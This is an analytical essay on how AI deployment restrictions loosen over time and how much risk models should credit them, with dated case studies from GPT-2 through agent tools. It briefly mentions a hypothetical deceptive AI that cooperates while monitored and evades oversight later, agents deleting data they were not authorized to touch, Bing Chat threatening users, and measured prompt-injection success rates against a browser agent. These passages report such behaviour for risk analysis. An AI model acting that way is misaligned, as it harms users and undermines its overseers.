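# How AI deployment restrictions erode and how much credit a risk model should give them

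## What a deployment restriction changes in a risk estimate

A deployment restriction is a limit that a developer or a government sets on who may use an AI system, for what, how much, or with which tools, or on whether anyone may modify it. Developers of large AI models often launch a new model under several of these limits. A developer might offer the model only to customers it has vetted, cap each customer's hourly requests, and not let customers train the model further on their own data. Many of these limits loosen later, sometimes on a schedule published at launch and sometimes without notice.

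Restricting a model's deployment lowers the risk estimate because less use generally means fewer chances for something to go wrong. An analyst who expects a model to reach a few hundred vetted firms will estimate lower expected harm than one who expects it to reach anyone with an internet connection. The lower estimate is right only while the restriction lasts. If the estimate covers a year and the restriction ends after three months, most of the year's use happens under conditions the analyst left out.

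### Event rate and exposure

The calculation underneath most such estimates is a multiplication. The event rate is the expected number of harmful events per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use in which such an event could occur:

expected harmful events = event rate × exposure

Nuclear engineers have long accounted for exposure when estimating risk. The Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research center, defines exposure time as how long the events of interest can occur, and it requires a stated unit, such as years in which a reactor is running. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI, defining exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur.

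For AI agents (systems that take actions through tools, such as running code, browsing or sending email), a convenient unit of exposure is the agent-hour, or one agent working for one hour. Suppose the harmful event is an agent deleting data it wasn't authorized to touch, which happens on average once per million agent-hours. If customers run the agent for 200,000 hours a month, the exposure over twelve months is 2.4 million agent-hours, so the expected number of events is 2.4.

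That figure is an average, and the actual count could be zero or five. If the events occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − e^(−2.4), or about 91%. For much rarer events, the chance of at least one nearly equals the expected number. At one event per billion agent-hours, the expected number is 0.0024 and the chance of at least one is about 0.24%.

The choice of unit and period can change how alarming the same risk looks. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can seem improbable per interaction but likely per year, because the probability accumulates across users and over time. In the example, the risk can be correctly described as a one-in-a-million chance of a deletion in any given agent-hour or a 91% chance of at least one during the year.

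Incident counts mislead in a similar way when they are reported without exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example. Crash reports to the US road-safety regulator do not adjust for miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road tends to report more crashes even if its cars are no worse. The paper also discusses a study of Waymo's robotaxis that could calculate crash rates because it had mileage data, covering 7.14 million miles driven with passengers and no human driver.

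AI developers rarely publish usage figures equivalent to those miles. Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders seldom know how many people use a given system or how many conversations they have with it. They recommend combining partial sources, and giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The lack of usage data makes restrictions harder to study, since exposure is the quantity a restriction should lower.

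The multiplication also leaves out how bad each event is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds severity as a third factor because a frequent minor harm may matter less than a rare catastrophic one. Holding severity constant makes the effect of exposure easier to see, but some restrictions, such as a rule that keeps agents out of hospitals and power grids, also lower severity.

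### What the different restrictions limit

It helps to break exposure into parts:

exposure = number of users × hours per user × share of those hours in which the event could occur

The 200,000 agent-hours a month might come from 5,000 users who each run the agent for 40 hours, with the agent able to delete data the whole time. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which urges developers to prepare to restrict models already on the market, lists many possible limits. Most of them fit one of five types.

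| What the restriction limits | Example | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Access for vetted firms only | Number of users |
| Purposes | A ban on use in critical infrastructure | Share of hours in which the event could occur |
| Volume | A cap on prompts per hour | Hours per user |
| Tools and permissions | An agent that can read files but not delete them | Share of hours in which the event could occur |
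| Modification | No further training by customers; model files kept private | Use of altered copies, including copies the developer cannot see |

How much a limit on users lowers risk depends on who it excludes as well as how many. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks and gives each way of releasing a model an "exposure scalar", a multiplier that equals 1 for open public access through the developer's servers. For access limited to trusted customers, the multiplier is 0.001 for low-skill criminals and 0.09 for state-level attackers, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer. These values are assumptions that nobody has measured, but the ninetyfold gap illustrates why the number of users is a poor measure of exposure.

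A ban on using an AI system for certain purposes works only to the extent that users obey it or the developer can catch those who don't. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, observe that terms of use can be difficult to enforce. A ban that holds can remove a great deal of risk with little loss of usefulness. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, contrast an AI system that transliterates archival documents for a military with one that takes part in targeting, where the environment is the same but the risk is very different.

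An invented case in *Deployment Corrections* suggests that a cap on volume can reduce exposure by more than the share of use it removes. In the example, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts after feedback from users. Agents built on the model, which used to stall several minutes into each hour, can now run without interruption. Startups sell them to mainstream customers, and somebody eventually uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The old cap had made a whole category of use impractical, which an analyst counting prompts would have missed.

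To assess tools and permissions, the analyst has to consider what an agent could do as well as what it has done so far. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances, the resources through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, its authorization to use them. An agent may have access to a social media site and be able to read posts there but lack permission to publish any. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the exposure figure should also include dormant permissions and unused tool access. An agent that could delete files would then add to exposure even if it had never deleted one. Banking rules similarly count part of a customer's undrawn credit line as lending, because borrowers may draw on it under stress.

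Limits on modification are the hardest to fit into the formula. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, can override a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. A ban on fine-tuning therefore limits both the event rate and the exposure. Publishing the model's weights, its numerical parameters, removes more controls, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy without the developer's monitoring or usage caps. Anterola and colleagues set the multiplier for open weights at 2, twice that of public access.

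Their formula for the multiplier also includes leakage, which the simple breakdown above lacks. The formula multiplies actor access, capability retention (how much of the model's ability remains available), throughput and detection failure, then adds leakage. Because leakage is added, reducing the other four terms does not reduce it. A developer could cut its customer list to almost nobody and still face the risk from stolen accounts or a stolen model.

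### When access widens partway through

Suppose the developer in the first example keeps its restriction for three months and then widens access tenfold, to 2 million agent-hours a month. The event rate stays at one per million agent-hours.

| Period | Agent-hours | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | 0.6 million | 0.6 |
| Months 4–12 | 18 million | 18 |
| Whole year | 18.6 million | 18.6 |

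The exposure term has to vary with time. An analyst who applied the launch figure to the whole year would have forecast 2.4 events, when the right total is almost eight times that. Using the year's average of 1.55 million agent-hours a month gives the right annual total but the wrong figure for nearly every other period. It implies 4.65 events in the first quarter instead of 0.6, and it underestimates the following year, when exposure is 2 million agent-hours a month throughout.

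The same arithmetic gives the restriction's credit, which is the fraction by which the analyst should lower the estimate because of it. Without a restriction, the year would have brought 24 million agent-hours and 24 expected events. A restriction that lasted all year would have cut the expected events by 90%, while one that lasted three months cuts them by 22.5%.

The error grows with the gap between restricted and open access. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues put the added cyber harm at about $67.9 billion a year under public access and $0.32 billion under trusted access. Only the trusted-access estimate is below their reference level of $1 billion. Their multipliers do not account for changes in access over time. If the developer opened the model to the public after three months, the same numbers would give roughly $51 billion for the year,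 and less than four days of public access would be enough to push the annual figure past $1 billion. The dollar amounts depend on assumed inputs, so they deserve little weight individually. But the sensitivity to timing comes from the large ratio between the two harm estimates, and it would remain even if either estimate changed substantially.

These examples assume the date of the change is known. An analyst seldom knows it and has to use persistence, the probability that a restriction is still in force at a given time. The examples also hold the event rate constant as access grows, which may understate the risk. Later customers may be less carefully vetted than the first ones, and a rate measured on agents that could only read files is weak evidence about agents that can delete them.

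A model that waits for a chosen moment to misbehave may not cause harm in proportion to its use, so a rate of harm multiplied by exposure may be a poor estimate of its risk. *Deployment Corrections* raises the possibility of a deceptive system that recognizes when people are testing or monitoring it and cooperates until it can evade them.

### Planned widening and erosion

Developers plan some loosening of restrictions from the start. In a staged release, a developer expands access in steps so that evidence from each step can inform the next. The first well-known case was OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies with the most advanced general-purpose models, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, in which a developer might start with vetted users and gradually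 expand access based on monitoring after launch.

Planned widening is loosening that follows a schedule or test the developer announced when it set the restriction. Erosion is loosening that nobody announced in advance, or that came before the announced test was met. Unlike erosion, planned widening can go into a risk estimate's exposure figures from the start. If the developer in the example had announced a tenfold expansion for month four, on launch day an analyst could have put the exposure at 18.6 million agent-hours.

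"Erosion" and "planned widening" describe how a change relates to an earlier commitment, not whether the change was wise. A developer may erode a restriction for a sound reason, dropping a limit because it has learned that the model is safer than it feared, even though it never stated a test for doing so. A planned widening can still be dangerous if the announced test was weak.

Telling the two apart requires a record of the restriction's wording, the date it took effect, and any schedule or test the developer announced at that time. The record also needs the date and size of each later loosening and, if there was a test, the result the developer had when it loosened the restriction. The developer's stated reason is useful but cannot replace the test result. A general promise to expand access over time includes neither a date nor a test, so an outsider cannot check a later change against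 it.

The European Commission text requires much of this from companies that sign it. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. They must update the report if those reasons are materially undermined, and the text lists access to additional tools as one change that could undermine them. Each update includes a changelog with the date, the version number, and how and why the report changed. A larger customer base or a higher usage cap is less clearly covered, and seems to count only if it materially changes how people use the model. The public gets only summaries of the reports, where necessary, so outside researchers will often have to reconstruct the sequence of changes from announcements and product pages.

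### What counts as commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is a common explanation for why restrictions loosen early. The term refers to incentives that a developer has to loosen a restriction because of rivals' launches, revenue targets, or customer demand. It does not cover new safety evidence, a government order, or a new data center that lets a company serve customers it previously had to turn away. However, a company short of revenue will be quicker to use the extra capacity.

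Solaiman and colleagues say that competitive pressure to deploy faster, widen access and reduce friction for users is one factor in how well a developer can manage a system at scale. Stix and colleagues similarly expect that even developers who start out careful will give AI systems more tools, more permissions and more sensitive work over time, because the expected economic gain will grow with the systems' abilities.

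Customer demand builds up after launch. Once businesses have built products on a model, any new limit breaks something they sell. *Deployment Corrections* predicts that developers will face stronger objections from customers and shareholders as more comes to depend on the model. It notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. If the prediction is right, restrictions are easiest to impose at launch and become harder to tighten with every month of use.

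Commercial pressure and erosion can each occur without the other. A company can widen access to raise revenue and still be following a release schedule it published. It can also drop a limit unannounced because its engineers concluded that the limit did no good. Timing alone is weak evidence of commercial pressure. A developer that opens access a week after a rival's launch may have been responding to the rival, or may have finished its own tests that week, and only its internal records or the people who made the decision could show which.

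## Release records for GPT-2, the GPT-3 API and fine-tuning

OpenAI's dated announcements document several of its restrictions from start to end. The important facts about each are what the company restricted, what it said would have to happen before it loosened the limit, and how long the limit lasted. The image generator DALL-E 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, add two shorter records from 2022 and 2023.

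### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, it could sometimes write a coherent continuation of a page or more, which was new in 2019. OpenAI announced the model on February 14 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts.

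When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it set no criteria for releasing the full model. It said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It did not expect to keep the capability to itself, because some researchers could already reproduce the work. Withholding the model would at best limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

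In May, OpenAI released the next size up and began calling its approach a staged release. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a change from the February position. OpenAI's staff later gave a different account in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), writing that the company had adopted a staged release instead of publishing the full model in February.

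| Release | Parameters | Share of full size | Time since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2019 | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | About 11 weeks |
| August 20, 2019 | 774 million | 50% | About 15 weeks |
| November 5, 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 11 weeks |

The difference between the two accounts affects a risk estimate. If OpenAI had announced the stages in February, the later releases would count as planned widening. It announced neither a schedule nor a test for later releases, so the May release was erosion by the definitions used here, however carefully the company explained it. In February, a forecaster would have had only OpenAI's promise of further discussion in August.

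In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind. This gave a forecaster more information than in February, when the full model was to stay private until OpenAI decided otherwise. It was the closest OpenAI came to announcing a test, but OpenAI did not say what finding, or how much misuse, would stop the release.

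### Whether the evidence supported each step

The case for the May release rested mostly on judgment. OpenAI argued that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could train something similar. It listed the factors it weighed, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish their own versions, and how much demand there was for good uses. It gave no numbers for these factors and said it was unsure about some of them. The outside partnerships were just starting, so none of their results could inform the decision.

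Several of the results available in August gave reasons for caution. In one group of readers surveyed by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI also estimated that software for detecting machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s.

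A detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written text can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If one post in a thousand is machine-written, then out of 100,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000 written by people.

In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, OpenAI said the credibility research had made it more cautious about releasing language models. That research indicated that people found GPT-2's text convincing. But OpenAI had seen no misuse, had a growing list of helpful applications such as code completion and grammar correction, and knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. These are reasonable grounds for a release, but they are different from OpenAI's grounds for withholding the model in February, when it feared that the text would convince people.

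OpenAI relied on a second Cornell survey for the November release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran it, gave each of the three larger models the first sentence of a news story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. OpenAI generated 300 continuations per model, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

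The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. OpenAI concluded that the full model added little to what was already public and became more inclined to release it.

This answer is fair but narrow. By November the 774-million-parameter model had been out for 11 weeks and could not be recalled. But a developer that compares each model only with the last one it released can take a series of small steps without ever assessing their combined effect. The August release brought the larger gain in credibility, 0.65 points, and Kreps and McCain's write-up of the survey is dated October. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May model.

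The average may also be the wrong statistic for propaganda, since a propagandist can generate many stories and post the best. Among the full model's readers, 19 of 200 gave their story top marks on all three scales, compared with 14 of 200 for the next size down. That difference is small too, and the survey covered a single news topic. The survey supports little more than the claim that the two largest models were similar at writing one kind of story with little human help.

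The other main partner study was less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote text largely consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder to identify as machine-written for an existing detector, built for a similar model called Grover, although the detector still almost never mistook human text for machine text.

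This finding bears directly on the decision to publish weights, because anyone who has them can repeat the exercise without OpenAI's knowledge. In August the company had said that partner findings might change its plan. In November it reported this one alongside the release and did not explain why it hadn't changed the plan. One possible reason is that the smaller public models already allowed the same thing, but in that case the finding came too late to inform the releases that first made it possible.

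OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues describe the monitoring behind that statement. Staff watched public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but it had declined by mid-May, and they saw few signs that the participants had the skills to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out activity by governments or sophisticated criminals.

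A quiet period of this length is weak evidence about rare or hidden events. If harmful events occur independently at a steady rate and observers see none, a common rule puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at 3 divided by the exposure observed. Imperfect detection raises that limit. If OpenAI's monitoring would have caught one case in ten, finding none in 11 weeks would still have been compatible with as many as 3 ÷ (0.1 × 11), or about 2.7, cases a week. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, as OpenAI published no detection rate. The public also had only the smaller models during those weeks.

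### Whether nine months was enough

Nine months was a short time for the studies that OpenAI and its partners had planned, and the partners had less. OpenAI said in May that it was sharing the larger models with them, after what Solaiman and colleagues call extensive negotiation over legal terms. That left at most six months before the full release. Of the four partner institutions, Cornell and Middlebury had results ready for the November report. The University of Oregon was still developing its tests for bias. Middlebury was also still planning a linguistic analysis and a survey of whether extremism experts could tell real propaganda from fake.

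A journal published the Cornell work as *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020) on November 20, 2020, just over a year after the full release. It covered three experiments, including one on how readers' party loyalties affect their response to machine-written news. OpenAI did not need to wait for peer review, which is slow, to use the results, but the survey it used was a small part of what its partners set out to learn. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard time frame, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

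A longer delay might have achieved little, because others could train a similar model. Shortly after the August release, students at Brown University trained their own version of the full model and put its weights online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to be able to build on it. One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

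Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also reproduced GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking with other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover for a time. OpenAI's restraint therefore seems to have influenced others somewhat, but one group's release was enough to end the restriction in practice. If a restriction counts as lapsed once someone bypasses it, the limit on the full GPT-2 lasted about six months. OpenAI released the full model itself three months later.

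### The GPT-3 API

OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer keeps the weights and can cut off any customer's access. When OpenAI (2020) opened the API on June 11, 2020, with models from the GPT-3 family, it limited access to a private beta. It said it felt safer to start this way and widen access over time than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access if people found harmful uses.

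By September 2020, even customers already in the beta needed OpenAI to review each application before it went live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky the application was, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was, since a tool that writes unlimited text on any subject is more useful to a spammer than one that summarizes a school textbook. Customers could make approval more likely by keeping a person in the loop, capping the length of outputs or restricting topics.

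On November 18, 2021, a little over 17 months after launch, OpenAI ended the waitlist for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). It credited progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) adds that the company had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

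These reasons are more specific than any OpenAI gave in May 2019, but OpenAI had not announced them as conditions beforehand. In 2020 it had said only that access would broaden. No outsider could have checked in mid-2021 whether the content filter was good enough, because OpenAI had not said how good it needed to be. The change counts as erosion in the technical sense, though it was quite possibly a sensible decision.

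The waitlist also kept exposure low for less time than its end date suggests. By the day it ended, tens of thousands of developers were already using OpenAI's models through the API. An analyst who treated the whole 17 months as a small private trial would have missed most of that growth. A waitlist limits how fast users arrive, so their number keeps rising while the restriction is in force unless the developer stops admitting people.

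OpenAI's 2022 review also includes a rare measurement of a restriction's effect. The company had limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because it expected propagandists to use the model for long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke its policies. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. A risk model that assumed the length limit greatly reduced disinformation would have been wrong even while the limit was in force.

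According to the same review, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. This is evidence that the company was monitoring use and could act, but it does not show how much misuse the company missed. OpenAI also gave no usage figures from which to calculate a rate.

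OpenAI later stopped requiring developers to register their applications. *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the notice. OpenAI would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. It believed this would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". The thread is undated, but OpenAI was still reviewing use cases in March 2022, and one reply complains about the wait for GPT-4, which OpenAI opened to paying API customers in July 2023, so the requirement ended between those dates.

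Prior review can keep a risky application from reaching the public, whereas monitoring lets the developer catch it only after it has begun operating. Some exposure therefore always comes first, and the amount depends on how fast the developer notices and acts. Monitoring does show what customers actually do, while a reviewer sees what they say they will do. OpenAI may have been right that the change was an improvement, but the notice gave no figures comparing the two approaches.

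### DALL-E 2 and Bing Chat

The waitlist for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 lasted a much shorter time, just under six months. The company introduced the model to a small group of users on April 6, 2022, began inviting a million people from the waitlist in July, and opened sign-ups to everyone on September 28. By then DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day, so here too exposure had grown long before the restriction formally ended.

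During those months, Midjourney began an open beta on July 12, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had already leaked, on August 22. Thirty-seven days after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI opened sign-ups for DALL-E 2, attributing the change to what it had learned from use and to better safety systems. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the restriction was protecting less by the end, because people without access to DALL-E 2 could use Midjourney or Stable Diffusion instead.

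Bing Chat is unusual because its limit was a number that Microsoft changed repeatedly. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group on February 7, 2023. Within days, users were posting long conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replying in a tone the company had not intended. On February 17, Microsoft capped the number of turns (one question and one reply each).

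| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | No cap | No cap |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Early June | 30 | 300 |

Both caps rose sixfold in under four months, and the first increase came after four days. Because some cap was in force throughout, the point at which the restriction lapsed is hard to date. If trouble began at around 15 questions, as Microsoft explained, then a cap of 5 kept users well below that point, but a cap of 15 let them reach it. On that reading, the restriction stopped serving its original purpose after about a month.

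This assumes the chatbot itself stayed the same, which is doubtful because Microsoft was adjusting it in the same weeks. A fifteenth question in March may have been safer than one in February. Whether raising the cap increased the risk depends on how much the event rate in long sessions had fallen, and the sequence of caps alone cannot show that.

The caps are a real example similar to the hypothetical hourly prompt limit described earlier, which reduced risk more than it reduced use. Microsoft said most people found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so most users would hardly have noticed the February limit. But if nearly all the alarming replies came from long conversations, the limit could have prevented most of the harm, and raising it could have brought most of that harm back.

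### Fine-tuning

OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its policy on fine-tuning. In June 2020 it advertised that API customers could train its models on their own examples, though the private beta limited who could be a customer. It opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to API users generally in December 2021. It added fine-tuning for the newer GPT-3.5 in August 2023, about six months after that model reached the API. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organizations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models.

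OpenAI's main check at the GPT-3.5 launch was to screen customers' training data for unsafe material, using its moderation tool and a second system based on GPT-4. Such screening can stop a customer who uploads instructions for a crime. It is less suited to catching the accidental loss of safeguards that Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues warned of, because the data in that case may contain nothing objectionable.

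OpenAI was slower to open fine-tuning for GPT-4, and from late 2023 it let only selected customers fine-tune the model. For later models, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists when each was released and when fine-tuning opened.

| Model | Release in the API | Fine-tuning opened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 20, 2024 | 99 days |
| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | July 23, 2024 | 5 days |
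| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | April 14, 2025 | None |
| o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | May 7, 2025 | 21 days |

The delay for GPT-4o depends partly on which release it is measured from, because the version customers fine-tuned had been out for only two weeks. o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it needed a different method called reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers during training. Even allowing for these differences, by 2025 a new OpenAI model could be open to modification on the day it launched. An analyst who assumed a protected period of several months, based on GPT-3.5, would have been wrong about GPT-4.1 from its first day.

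OpenAI then began to withdraw fine-tuning. According to a developer's post in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a 2026 forum thread, only versions of GPT-4.1 were still open to ordinary fine-tuning, and o4-mini was open to reinforcement fine-tuning. The post did not list the GPT-5 models, which had reached the API in August 2025. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed the self-serve service to organizations that had never used it. On July 2, it also closed the service to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

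Existing fine-tuned models keep running for as long as OpenAI supports the models underneath them. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products due for retirement, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o4-mini. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions are due to shut down, along with their fine-tuned copies, on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last date for new training.

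In the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a user quoted part of the company's email to customers. The quoted part said the company was winding down the service but gave no reason, and the user guessed that the aim was to save money. The motive makes no difference to an exposure estimate at first, since fewer customers can alter the models either way, but it matters for a forecast because a company that closed a service to save money might reopen it if costs fell.

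OpenAI will retire the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release, without ever having opened self-serve fine-tuning for it. A list of restrictions that lapsed would leave this case out. When a model is in commercial use for such a short time, a restriction does not need to last long to cover the model's entire period of exposure, at least if the developer keeps the weights.

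### How long the restrictions lasted

| Restriction | Start | Lapse | Months in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters, withheld | February 2019 | May 2019 | 3 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, withheld | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 |
| GPT-2, full model, withheld | February 2019 | November 2019 (copied by others in August) | 9 (or 6) |
| GPT-3 API waitlist | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 |
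| GPT-3 API application review or registration | By September 2020 | Between March 2022 and July 2023 | 18 to 37 |
| DALL-E 2 waitlist | April 2022 | September 2022 | 6 |
| Bing Chat, sessions capped below 15 turns | February 2023 | March 2023 | 1 |
| No fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | August 2023 | 6 |
| No fine-tuning of GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 | 3 |
| No fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | July 2024 | Under 1 |
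| No fine-tuning of o4-mini | April 2025 | May 2025 | Under 1 |
| No self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-5 | August 2025 | None | 16, still in force |

Nine of the twelve restrictions ended within a year, and the median duration was six months. It would be a mistake to use that median in a risk model, because the table contains the cases people remember, and people more readily remember a restriction whose end made news. A limit that a developer set in 2021 and never changed produces no announcement. If the table were missing twelve such limits, all still in force, fewer than half of the full set would have lapsed, and the median would be longer than the table could measure.

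The twelve records are not independent either. Eleven are OpenAI's, and the other concerns a product built on an OpenAI model. Five reflect OpenAI's changing policy on a single service, fine-tuning. They provide almost no evidence about developers with different customers or finances.

Some of the numbers also depend on definitions. Bing Chat's restriction lasted four days if the first increase in its cap counts as the lapse, but it has no end date if any cap counts as a restriction. Leaving out GPT-4.1, which had no restricted period, makes OpenAI's fine-tuning limits look more durable than they were. No row records how much use took place before and after the change, so a restriction that held back a few thousand people has the same weight as one that held back millions.

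These cases show that launch restrictions can lapse within a year, including at a company that had published its reasons for caution, so the default assumption in a risk model should not be that a restriction will last a full year. Estimating how often restrictions lapse would require a list of every restriction in force at the launch of a defined set of models, compiled before anyone checked which ones had ended.

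## Agent access and measured use

OpenAI's early restrictions mostly limited who could generate text or images with a model. Agents also need limits on which tools they can use and whose approval they need before acting. Developers have loosened many of these limits since 2023. Users have loosened others, usually by changing a setting, which doesn't appear in release records. Exposure has also grown even where the rules stayed the same, because more people use AI and they use it more heavily.

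### How agents gained tools

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (March 23, 2023) announced connections to services such as Instacart and Expedia, along with a web browser and a Python interpreter. At first, only people invited from a waitlist could use them. The browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. The interpreter ran code in an isolated sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI called the lack of internet access "the right initial tradeoff", which implied that the limit was temporary, but gave no date or test for ending it.

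On October 22, 2024, Anthropic began letting API customers have its model Claude operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic advised customers to run Claude on an isolated machine with few privileges, restrict which websites it could reach, and have a person confirm consequential actions. Because this was advice, the actual exposure depended on how many customers followed it.

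OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025, to US subscribers paying $200 a month. Unlike the 2023 browser, Operator could click buttons and fill in forms. In place of that restriction, OpenAI relied on Operator asking for confirmation before important steps and handing control to the user for passwords and payment details.

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. Subscribers paying $20 a month got access after waiting just under six months. PEX Network's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent that performs complex, multistep tasks* reports that the agent asked for confirmation before steps such as sending an email. A company spokesperson told Sherwood News that the agent would refuse high-risk tasks like banking "for now". The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry says OpenAI switched off the agent's memory at launch. A year later,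 OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Work agent was available on every plan in the desktop app, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

Internet access for code-running agents arrived faster. OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex on May 16, 2025, with no internet access while it worked. On June 3, 18 days later, it let users turn access on and choose which sites the agent could reach. Access stayed off by default, so someone checking only the default settings would have missed the change.

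In February 2026, OpenAI added network access to the containers where API customers' agents run code. *From model to agent*, by Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam of OpenAI, treats safe network access as one of the practical problems of building an agent. In 2023, the company had avoided that problem by not providing network access.

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, started with a much smaller group. Its August 2025 pilot admitted 1,000 subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

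When Anthropic tested the agent acting without approval, 23.6% of such attacks succeeded before the company added safeguards and 11.2% succeeded afterward. Anthropic recommended against running it this way and had the agent ask for confirmation by default. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) announced that the product was open to every paid plan. It also announced that Claude could act in the browser without approval for each step, with a safety classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checking each action first. The limit on users and the approval requirement had both loosened, so a risk estimate has to adjust for each change.

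### Dots

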